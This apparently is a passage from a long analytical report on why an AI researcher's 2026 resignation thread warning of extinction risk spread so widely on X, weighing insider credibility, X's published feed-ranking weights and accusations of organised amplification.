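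The clear meaning of Coxon's message is a better candidate explanation than the resignation. Sharma's farewell was full of poetry, and he warned of peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Axios' *AI+* (2026) noted that he was leaving partly to write poems. A reader could easily finish his letter without knowing what danger he meant. Leike's best-known line was about OpenAI's priorities, and Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw that month's departures as company politics after the brief firing of Sam Altman.

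The other clear difference is that Hubinger gave his support under his own name, with a job title and a percentage. Serving OpenAI employees had backed a right to warn the public in June 2024, but they withheld their names, so reporters couldn't name them in a headline.

Other insiders had already voiced concern when Coxon posted. Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that the times call for "extreme caution", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). A journalist on the Wednesday morning could therefore treat Coxon as one of several worried insiders from two rival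 companies. Sharma had also left amid other departures, in a smaller wave in February, but no scientist of Hubinger's rank said then that the worst version of the warning was true.

Hubinger's support probably helped the warning spread, but the wording and the political mood had changed since the earlier resignations as well.

### What experiments say about message and messenger

Researchers have tested the effect of the message more often than the effect of who delivers it. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms such as bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this finding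 as evidence against the theory that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present problems. The experiments also show that a headline can raise concern somewhat without a famous resignation behind it.

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, questioned American and Dutch participants before and after they saw an article or video about extinction from AI, and found that they were more aware of the risk afterwards. People who have just read or watched something about a danger will have it in mind, so this is weak evidence of lasting belief.

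The largest shift was in a small and unusual group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority had little room to grow and rose from 93 to 96 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

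Most of Coxon's audience must have been closer to the newcomers than to the experts, which would help explain why a claim familiar inside the industry shocked people outside it. But the Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and a few sentences on a phone might have far less effect. There was also no comparison group.

None of these studies changed the speaker while keeping the words the same. The design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) doesn't do this either. It randomly assigned people to briefing packets that differed in technology and wording, including a fifth "Doomsday" packet about severe risks. To test the insider view directly, researchers would have to attribute Coxon's text to different people, such as a current employee, a former employee and an activist, and compare how many readers believed it.

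Older research on other subjects suggests that it would matter who gave the warning. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an argument about the powers of the courts and attributed it to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded people when he argued for stronger courts, which was against his own interest, but not when he argued for weaker ones. If readers saw Hubinger as speaking against Anthropic's interest, they had a similar reason to trust him.

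### The objection that fear is good for business

Sceptics deny that the resignation made the warning credible. Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, describes the suspicion that such warnings help make the companies' products look all-powerful, since a machine that might end civilisation would also seem able to handle routine work such as accounting. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC she was shocked by the posts, but said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the two companies' stock market listings, according to International Business Times.

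A second version of the objection concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Expensive safety rules may suit a company that can afford a large legal team and ruin a start-up that can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by one of its founders, eleven months before Coxon resigned, but sceptics could make the same charge against Coxon. VandeHei and Allen give them some support by describing the companies as practically begging for regulation while going full speed ahead.

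Coxon replied that the fear was not a marketing stunt and that he had no Anthropic shares to promote. His reply was fair but incomplete. At Stanford he gave a different explanation for why the companies talk about slowing down, saying they claim to support it only to appease their employees and prevent a mass exodus. If he is right, some of the executives' talk is insincere, but it is aimed at employees who are genuinely worried.

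The marketing theory fits "AI could kill all humans" much better than it fits "we do not yet have a plan". A company might like customers to think its product is terrifyingly capable, but it is harder to see why it would want investors to hear, weeks before a listing, that it doesn't know how to control what it is building. Coxon's temporary ban would also stop the companies from doing what investors pay them to do.

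*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the causal part of the theory weak as well. ChatGPT probably drew in the investment, and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction, so hype and fear could rise together without the fear causing the hype. The paper also argues that OpenAI's agreements restricting what people could say suggest the company was trying to limit discussion of every kind of harm. Kokotajlo's exit papers raise the same problem for the sceptics, because OpenAI is unlikely to have threatened departing employees' shares to keep them quiet if it had wanted them to publicise the risk of extinction.

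The capture theory is harder to dismiss because it doesn't need anyone to be lying. A researcher can sincerely call for regulation while the company's lobbyists make sure that the rules hurt its smaller rivals most. In that case the public would be right both to believe the researcher and to read the bill carefully. Anthropic's listing was the biggest ever, so the warnings evidently didn't scare investors away. Sceptics can count that as a success for the marketing, but investors would also have bought shares if they had never believed Coxon.

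## The view that X's ranked feed chose the post

However credible Coxon was, most people who saw his post didn't follow him. No outlet seems to have reported how many followers he had when he posted, but only a handful of accounts on X have even 100 million, so his followers can't explain the post's 169 million views. Some people will have reached it through a link from a friend or a news story, but most of the rest presumably saw it because X's software showed it to them. On this view, the software's ranking explains the surge, and a similar warning from somebody else might have spread as widely.

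Nobody prominent seems to have argued for this view at length, but it is a serious possibility. In *Going viral*, the epidemiologist Kucharski describes a talk of his that gained more views in a few days than in its first year. YouTube had put the video on its homepage, and almost 90 per cent of the viewers came from there or from the site's lists of suggested videos, although the surge had looked like word of mouth.

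X's equivalent of that homepage is the For You feed, which users see by default when they open the app. Even when someone reposts a post, the software determines whether that person's followers see it there.

### How the feed picks its posts

X published most of the code behind the feed on 13 August 2026, less than four weeks before Coxon posted, so outsiders can describe the ranking in unusual detail. The fullest accounts are Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the code with AI's help.

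When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A component called Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Other components, chiefly a model called Phoenix, search millions of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow for ones that resemble what the user has reacted to before. The software then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

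Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. It estimates the chance that this particular user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, block its author and so on, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. These were the main weights in August, as Antipov reports them:

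| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote or direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Clicking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Press reports disagree about the weights of a follow and a copied link. Business Today gives a follow a weight of 8 and says a copied link counts 80 times as much as a like. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, gives a follow a weight of about 4, eight times that of a like, and a copied link about 20, or 40 times. Business Today seems to have reported the follow's ratio to a like as its weight and doubled the ratio for a copied link.

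If the software estimates that a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post, a 1 per cent chance of replying and a 1 per cent chance of reposting, the post scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.085. A 0.05 per cent chance (one in 2,000) that the user will report the post subtracts 0.0005 × 234 = 0.117, which lowers the score to −0.032. The software squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, ranking those posts below every post whose score was already positive, so this user will almost certainly never see the post.

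That example assumes an unusually high chance of a report. X says that reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes. At that rate, the chance of a report here would be under 0.005 per cent, and the deduction would be under 0.012.

After the release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a correction the next day. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, so a report mostly affects what X recommends to people who behave like the person who made it. Critics of Coxon's post therefore could not have suppressed it just by reporting it in large numbers, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports might still influence other parts of X's system.

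The weight on copied links may have helped Coxon a good deal. If the predictions matched the first post's actual rates of likes and reposts on average, likes and reposts together added only about 0.003 to its score. If one viewer in 1,000 copied the link, copying would have added 0.02, six times as much. A warning that AI might kill everyone is the sort of thing people send to their families, but X doesn't publish how often people copied the link.

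### Why strangers saw only one of the seven posts

The software adjusts each post's score before it fills the feed. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, and applies the same reduction to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. It also lowers the score of each further post by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third about 44 per cent. If several posts from one conversation remain, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

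Coxon's seven posts formed one conversation, so the feed would usually have shown people only one of them. This is probably much of the reason the first post has the huge count.

The software then selects 50 posts, checks whether X's rules allow it to show them, and displays 35. Coxon's post evidently passed these checks, which are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If X's systems flag a post as possible spam, for example, X may still show it to the author's followers but leave it out of everyone else's recommendations.

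X's published code leaves out the systems that use its chatbot, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also pointed out that nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs the published code.

The weights also change. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another AI-assisted reading of the code, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested" by early December. The first change it lists to the "not interested" weight dates from late September, so the August figures are probably close to those in use when Coxon posted.

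### The July change in favour of friends

On 13 July Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced "a small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals, the people they follow who also follow them. He said X had noticed that the ranking lacked information about mutuals, so people saw fewer friends in their replies, which felt like a battleground with strangers. He also claimed that the change would help clusters form around shared interests.

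Users agreed that something had changed but disagreed about how much and whether they liked it. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, had an AI model count the first 300 items in his feed and found that 37 per cent came from accounts he followed, up from 27 per cent in April. Others he quotes put the share at 90 per cent or more. Some were delighted to see their friends again, while others complained that they now saw nobody else and asked for a few popular posts from the wider site. Yet two months later, a stranger's post reached more than 100 million views in a day.

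In the published code, when two people follow each other, an original post by one of them gets a reply weight of 20 instead of 5 in the other's feed. In the example above, without the report, the post's score rises from 0.085 to 0.235 for a mutual and falls to 0.064 for a stranger after the discount. AI researchers presumably follow one another a lot, so the change could have put Coxon's post at the top of his colleagues' feeds in the first hour, when their replies would have helped it most. But the change gave the post no direct help with strangers, and if anything made them harder to reach, because the post now had to compete with higher-scoring posts from their own mutuals.

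X also boosts posts from small accounts. In August, the software could lift a post to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 views. By December, Mick found a similar boost for accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. Even if Coxon qualified, the August version would have stopped boosting his post once it reached 1,000 views.

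### Signs that the feed carried it

The timing of the views supports this explanation. Antipov and Mick both say that the For You feed drops posts after 48 hours, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the limit differs between parts of the system and describes a universal cut-off as too simple. Coxon's post would have reached the 48-hour limit on Thursday evening, and its view count rose by only about 4 million between about Friday and Sunday morning. Newspapers and television were still covering him, so if people had mainly been coming to the post from the news, the count should have kept climbing for longer. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because interest in news on X fades within two days even without a limit in the software.

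Changes to the feed's software could also explain why earlier warnings did worse. X released a new version of Phoenix around 1 April, according to thezvi, and in July it changed how the feed treats friends. Leike and Sharma both posted before either change, so their view counts are not strictly comparable with Coxon's.

X later built a setting that would cut a stranger's post by 70 per cent if it drew more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, a pattern X labels "negativity". Mick found the setting, which was still switched off in December. Coxon's post had about 21 reposts for every 100 likes, three times the limit. If X had switched the setting on before September, the same post would presumably have reached far fewer people.

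Some also suspect that someone at X promoted the post by hand. People have accused Elon Musk of similar interference before, mostly to boost his own posts. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic reported in 2024 that views of his posts rose by 138 per cent after mid-July that year, and they suspected a change to the ranking. But Musk had just endorsed Donald Trump, on the day a gunman shot Trump, and a Slashdot commenter objected that this would have attracted more views anyway. No comparable evidence has emerged about Coxon's post.

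### Experiments on what the feed promotes

Researchers can measure the effect of ranking by comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023 with 806 users of Twitter, as X was then called. They collected the posts at the top of each user's ranked feed and the ones a chronological feed would have put there, and asked the user about both sets. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the ranked ones expressed anger, against 52 per cent of the chronological ones, and 46 per cent of the ranked ones expressed hostility to political opponents, against 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the ranked political posts to the chronological ones.

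So a ranked feed can favour posts that people react to over posts they want. An August 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* suggests that X's feed still does. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the paper found that the software put engagement above everything else and showed people ragebait, especially self-described Democrats. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), apparently about the same study, says the software wrongly treats outrage as interest.

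Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested whether the feed also changes people's opinions. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who moved to the ranked feed used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists (Nature Asia, 2026). The shift in priorities was about 5 percentage points. Moving people off the ranked feed had little effect on their opinions or on whom they followed, probably in part because they kept following the accounts they had found through it.

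The same study found that the ranked feed showed more posts by activists and fewer by traditional news outlets. If this was still true in September 2026, the feed would have favoured Coxon's post over a newspaper's post about him. That might partly explain why so many people read the story in his words, without the qualifications a reporter would have added.

These studies support the feed view only indirectly. Two of them used software that X has since replaced, and they mostly found that the feed amplified partisan hostility. But Coxon attacked companies rather than a party, and senators from both parties took up his concerns. The studies also measured whole feeds, and anger across a feed can rise by 10 percentage points without any single post reaching 100 million views.

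### Whether emotional wording spreads by itself

Perhaps the ranking only exaggerated people's habit of sharing moral and emotional language. In 2017 William Brady and colleagues analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate", and found that each one in a tweet was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. An accusation that companies are gambling with our lives sounds like this kind of language.

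Other researchers have disputed the finding. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn applied the same method to further sets of tweets in 2021 and got inconsistent results. They also showed that the method could produce nonsense, because the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet also predicted retweets. With enough tweets and no experiment, irrelevant features can look like causes of sharing. Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a replication registered in advance and a pooled analysis of the available studies, which put the effect at roughly 13 per cent per word. The words are probably linked to sharing, but these studies don't show that they cause it, since writers who use them may also choose angrier subjects or have angrier followers.

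Even taken at face value, the effect is too small to explain Coxon's reach. His post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. If each moral-emotional word raised sharing by 20 per cent, and views rose in step with sharing, Coxon's post would have needed about 18 more such words than Leike's, since 1.2 to the power of 18 is about 27. At 13 per cent per word it would have needed about 27 more, and one opening post hardly has room for either number.

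A ranked feed could enlarge such an effect by rewarding the reactions that emotional words provoke. Facebook, for example, once gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, as the Washington Post reported in 2021. After evidence that angry reactions were promoting misinformation and other low-quality content, Facebook cut the angry face's weight in stages to zero.

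### Why people reacted

The main weakness of the feed view is that the software learns from what people do. thezvi explains that X's new code uses the accounts that have already reacted to a post to predict whether others will. Some people therefore had to like, answer or share Coxon's post before Phoenix could predict that millions more would, and the ranking doesn't explain why they did. The feed also applied the same rules to every other post that evening. Aidan Clark of OpenAI had publicly wondered only hours earlier whether things were moving too fast, but he did not become widely known.

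A defender can answer that small early differences grow. When a few people react to a post, the feed shows it to more people like them, some of whom react too. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts used an online music site to show how large this effect can be. They split about 14,000 visitors into separate groups, each of which could see only its own members' downloads. One song came first in one group and fortieth out of 48 in another. Very good songs rarely did badly and very bad ones rarely did well, but luck mattered a great deal for most songs. On this argument, Coxon's post had to be good enough to compete and then lucky in its first hour, and there is no deeper reason for its success.

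That answer is reasonable when two similar posts spread unequally, but it is less convincing here because Coxon's post had obvious advantages from the start, including the newspaper exclusive and Hubinger's quick support. The first reposts may not have been chance either, if campaigners had arranged them in advance.

### What X could release

X's published code can't settle whether the ranked feed chose the post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* made this point about a 2023 release, explaining that a post's reach depends on a feedback loop between users and software that only appears when the system runs. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* quotes a researcher who wanted to see the data X trains its model on, which the January 2026 release left out. The August release included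 synthetic data for people to experiment with.

Coxon himself may be able to learn a little more from Under the Hood, a tool X is testing that tells users whether X has given their account or posts labels that could limit their reach. So far it covers only a random group of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month. It would show him any such labels, but apparently not whether X had increased his reach.

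X could most usefully publish an hourly breakdown of views by source: the For You feed, the chronological feed, searches, profiles and outside links. If the For You feed's share were near Kucharski's 90 per cent, that would confirm that the software delivered the post. X could also run Coxon's post through the February version of the ranking, and Sharma's through the September version, to see how far each would have spread. This couldn't reproduce everything people would have done next, but it would show whether the new software ranked such warnings higher.

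To separate the feed's effect from the public's own interest, X would need to compare how similar strangers reacted when it first showed them each post. If people with no connection to AI replied to Coxon's post and copied its link about as often as they had with Sharma's, but X showed Coxon's to far more of them, the feed would be the main cause of its wider spread. If they reacted to Coxon's post many times more often, the cause would be what he wrote, who backed him or what the public had been through that summer.

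## The view that the surge was organised

Some of Coxon's critics are sure that somebody arranged the first reactions. On Wednesday evening, a day after the thread went up, Elon Musk commented that it looked like a set-up. When another user pointed out that the thread already had 120 million views, Musk replied that he didn't think this had ever happened to a new account with almost no previous activity. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, thought the posts and the reactions looked choreographed. Musk then suggested that someone had laid the groundwork for a psychological operation. Forbes reviewed the exchange and found that neither man had offered evidence, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026).

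Musk was unusually well placed to find evidence that the surge was organised. He owns X, whose staff can see which accounts shared the post, when each account was created and whether it behaves like a person. He published no such evidence. He also founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. According to Ámbito's *Elon Musk criticó las declaraciones del exinvestigador de Anthropic*, Coxon replied that he was real and meant what he had written, and that Musk could have asked xAI's researchers about him if he hadn't fired them.

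Other critics did bring evidence. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates the funding of charities and campaigns, wrote on 9 September that the post looked like the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI until March, made a similar case on the All-In podcast, which Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) translates into French. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, takes a milder view. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but thinks an organised movement helped Coxon choose his timing and get attention.

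### The newspaper and the first people to share

The Wall Street Journal published its story at 7.46 p.m. New York time and Coxon started his thread at 8.04, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that sides with Sacks. Sacks concluded that the Journal had agreed to hold the story until a set time, under an embargo, and published it a few minutes early by mistake.

He is surely right that the Journal knew in advance, but Coxon's exclusive with the paper was no secret. Sacks had a better question, which was who had put a little-known researcher in touch with the paper. He never got to ask it, because Coxon, who had offered to come on the podcast, cancelled that morning. There may have been no go-between, since anyone can write to a reporter who covers AI.

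Thayer also looked at who shared the post first. Townhall (2026) reports that three advocates of AI regulation did so within 15 minutes:

- Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigned for California's AI safety law
- Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for federal rules
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts where AI is heading

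The fourteenth was Max Nadeau, who works on AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field. Townhall calls all of these reposts, but Amuse on X says they were quote-posts, in which the user adds a comment. It also says the fourteenth came about 27 minutes after the thread began.

Critics find it suspicious that three professionals happened to be watching a dormant account on a Tuesday evening. This is a fair point, because posts from an account with hardly any followers appear in few feeds, and someone may well have sent them the link. But they could also have found the account through the Journal's story. If the story really came out 18 minutes before the thread, people who follow AI news for a living had time to read it and look for Coxon's account. Critics who cite the early article as proof of a plot therefore can't easily call the quick sharing inexplicable.

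The timing also counts against a large hidden operation. Fourteen quote-posts in 27 minutes is about one every two minutes, which is slow for a post that went on to get 169 million views. Someone with thousands of fake accounts at their disposal would probably have used them at the start. (Plain reposts may have come faster. X shows ordinary users the time of a quote-post but not of a repost.)

Politicians joined in the next morning. Bernie Sanders cited Coxon within 15 hours of the thread, and Illinois governor JB Pritzker followed 42 minutes later. Five days before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Sanders therefore already had a reason to cite a frightened insider, though even Sacks doesn't think he planned any of the surge.

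### The grants and the scholarship

The critics then followed the money. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with him, gives to many AI safety groups. According to Amuse on X, the grants it recommended in 2025 included over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and $516,000 for Encode AI. (Wildeford's employer is the AI Policy Network, and the newsletter doesn't explain how it and the Institute are connected.)

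A shared funder is weak evidence of coordination because only a few big donors support AI safety. Almost any three advocates who shared the post might have had a donor in common, even if they had never discussed Coxon. Amuse on X concedes that nobody has a document in which Tallinn directs a post.

Goertzel is more interested in Coxon's own past. In 2021, before he had worked on a frontier language model, Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a self-described "college of political technology" in London. The college has reportedly taken money from two funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the greatest dangers. According to the Capital Research Center's reading of foundation filings, Coxon also received $20,159 in 2022 from a "long-term future scholarship" programme at Good Ventures, the foundation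 of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel calls this online gossip for now, because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

Goertzel infers from this that Coxon was worried about AI before he started working on it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which came from the same movement, has long advised people to join the leading companies and change them from within. Goertzel finds that advice reasonable enough, but he objects that the press presented Coxon as a programmer who became frightened by his own work.

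The inference is plausible, though a fellowship and a scholarship don't prove what a person believed. If it is correct, it weakens the insider view a little. Coxon would already have been afraid before his three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so his fear would be weaker evidence of what goes on there. His report of what his colleagues believe is unaffected, because Hubinger and others confirmed it.

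Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning this exit. This is possible, and his short stay there makes it easier to imagine. But if he wanted to draw attention by resigning, he could have done so at OpenAI, where he had spent most of his career and had far more to describe. Amuse on X, which agrees with Sacks on nearly everything else, says that the fellowship and scholarship "fit either story".

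### The public relations firm

The strongest evidence of organisation came out on 24 September. Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics in Silicon Valley, had obtained an email in which a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence tried to book an interview for Coxon. Two people with direct knowledge also told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. RedState, a conservative site, says the email is dated 9 September, the day after the post. Asianet Newsable describes it as an attempt to book an interview for 9 September, which could mean that the firm sent it earlier.

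Also on 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked "with any third parties as far as this whistleblowing and coming out". "Not at all," Coxon replied.

RedState considers this answer plainly false, but it may not be. "Coming out" could mean the decision to speak, and Coxon may have thought Baier was asking whether somebody had put him up to it. There is also an innocent reason for a publicist to appear that day, since tens of millions of people had apparently seen the post overnight and one person can't answer every producer who calls. But if DEY. was already booking his interviews when he sat down with Baier, he gave viewers a misleading answer that he could have corrected with one more sentence.

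It would be more serious if DEY. had been involved before the post. One claim suggests that it was, but that claim is the least well supported. Pirate Wires says a single unnamed source told it that DEY. had "preemptively booked" Nate Soares for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's going public. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Pirate Wires made the claim in its own announcement of the story, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. RedState repeats the claim as established fact.

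If the source is right, DEY. knew the date beforehand. The firm needn't have learned it from Coxon, since a journalist preparing the story could have asked Soares for comment. Even so, professional publicists would have been ready for the day, and the account of a man simply posting his resignation would be wrong.

DEY. has ties to the movement. It represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, and has advised their institute. But its clients have included Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who thinks talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. It also works for the Ford Foundation and Stanford Medicine. With such varied clients, DEY. could have taken Coxon on to support the cause or as ordinary business.

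Coxon isn't among the clients DEY. lists publicly, and nobody has reported whether anyone paid for the firm's work, or who. Neither he nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires before it published, and no outlet seems to have reported a later reply from either.

### The group chat

According to Infobae, Coxon told CNN that he wrote the thread in a Google Doc with a friend and asked other people to repost it so that it might go a little viral. According to RedState, he also told the Washington Post that he had asked a group chat of roughly ten people to help amplify the post. The Post's article was headlined "AI researcher who warned of 'disaster' is now a target of the right".

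He told the Post as well that he hadn't worked with any organisations to promote the announcement "before posting it on X". Althouse, a blog by a retired law professor, picked this wording apart. It leaves room for help from individuals, and for help from organisations afterwards. Coxon has admitted to help from individuals, and the email suggests help from an organisation afterwards, so the statement to the Post may be exactly true and still leave out a good deal. (Althouse also noticed that the Post called the accusations against him ones made "with little evidence", which isn't the same as none.)

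It is unclear when Coxon set up the chat. According to RedState, he said he did it after posting. Infobae's summary of the CNN interview doesn't say when he made his requests, although he and his friend must have drafted the thread beforehand. If he gathered the ten in advance, this was seeding in the full sense, because he had chosen people who were ready to share the post as soon as it appeared. If he gathered them in the minutes afterwards, the effect on the post might have been much the same, but it would look more like he was messaging friends out of excitement than following a plan.

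Nor is it known who the ten were. If Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo were in the chat, their quick reactions need no further explanation. Coxon told TIME that Kokotajlo's project inspires him and that he hopes to do similar work, Goertzel notes, so it would be no great surprise if the two men were in touch. And if none of the three was in the chat, the critics would need some other sign of an arrangement with them. (Whether ten people could have carried the post so far is a separate matter.)

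### Publicity, coordination and fakery

Words such as "orchestrated" and "psyop" run together several practices that differ in how much they deceive people.

Ordinary publicity is open promotion by people who are honest about who they are. In undisclosed coordination, real people promote something by arrangement without telling the audience. Fake accounts misrepresent who is behind them, and one person may run hundreds. Astroturfing is an organised campaign disguised as spontaneous public opinion, with or without fake accounts.

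Karten's *How music marketing works* describes a clear case of the third practice. A marketing agency called Chaotic Good Projects built networks of social media pages, mostly on TikTok, to push the band Geese into people's recommendations. A listener would have taken them for fan pages. Even in this case, people disagreed about what was wrong. Karten's first reaction was partly that this is just how marketing works and partly that anyone paid to post a song should have to say so.

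Astroturfing is harder to identify, because the people who turn out may be sincere. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, a group with links to the Center for AI Safety, offers organisers $2,000 a week to help arrange student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. A sceptic called this astroturfing, but trade unions and charities also pay organisers, and Irreplaceable advertised the jobs. The group's failure to name its donors gives the charge more support. Nobody has linked the campaign to Coxon's post.

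The facts about Coxon fall mostly into the two milder categories:

| Fact | Reported by | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with the Journal before the post | Gizmodo, Amuse on X | Ordinary publicity |
| Three advocates share the post within 15 minutes, under their own names | Townhall | Ordinary publicity, unless someone shows they had agreed to do it |
| About ten people asked to amplify the post | RedState, citing the Washington Post | Undisclosed coordination, until Coxon disclosed it |
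| DEY. seeks an interview for Coxon | Asianet Newsable, citing Pirate Wires | Undisclosed coordination |
| DEY. books Soares in advance | SmokingJoe, copying Pirate Wires | Undisclosed coordination, if true |
| New account with little activity | Infobae, quoting Musk | None, because a real and identified man owns it |
| Scholarship of 2022 | Goertzel | None, because it has nothing to do with promoting the post |

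Nobody has published evidence that fake accounts spread the thread. To justify calling it astroturfing, the critics would have to show that organisers manufactured the appearance of public support, for example by arranging hundreds of the early reactions. A man who gives his own opinion under his own name without mentioning his publicist may be less than candid, but he isn't faking public support.

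### How researchers look for coordination

To test for the kind of arrangement the critics suspect, researchers usually begin with timing. Two strangers may share the same post on the same day, but they rarely do so within a minute of each other, and hardly ever repeatedly. So researchers link any two accounts that post the same thing almost simultaneously, discard the pairs that did so only once or twice, and see which accounts remain in tight clusters. They also check whether someone created the accounts in a batch, and whether their names, wording and hours of activity match.

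Looking for accounts that post the same content at the same time can work well as a way to detect organised campaigns. In 2022 David Schoch, Franziska Keller and colleagues examined the astroturfing campaigns that Twitter had identified and published. On average, 74 per cent of the accounts in a campaign had tweeted or retweeted the same content as another account at nearly the same moment, which ordinary users hardly ever did. The organisers gave their staff instructions and little reason to be creative, so many of them did the same thing at once.

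Groups of friends and activists are harder to tell apart from a campaign because their members follow the same people, get the same alerts and care about the same news. In 2020, Luis Vargas, Patrick Emami and Patrick Traynor trained software to distinguish disinformation campaigns from legitimate communities on Twitter. It was nearly perfect on later activity by campaigns it had been trained on, but did much worse on unfamiliar ones, mainly because it flagged more legitimate communities.

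A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen with Coxon. Suppose 300 people who work on AI policy look at X on a given evening, and each has a 2 per cent chance of seeing and sharing a big story about their field in its first 15 minutes. About six of them would then share it that fast without being asked. Both numbers are guesses, and the chance would be far lower for a post from an obscure account that nobody had told them about. But three early sharers from one small profession aren't remarkable once the news has reached that profession by any route.

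The critics' evidence is weak by the standards of this research, because fifteen minutes is a long window and the evidence covers only one post. A proper test would check whether the first hundred accounts to share the thread had repeatedly shared other posts within a minute of each other, then run the same check on the first hundred to share another big AI story. No critic seems to have done this. Even a positive result would show only that the accounts tended to act together. They could have done so through a paid campaign or through a group chat, which Coxon has already said existed.

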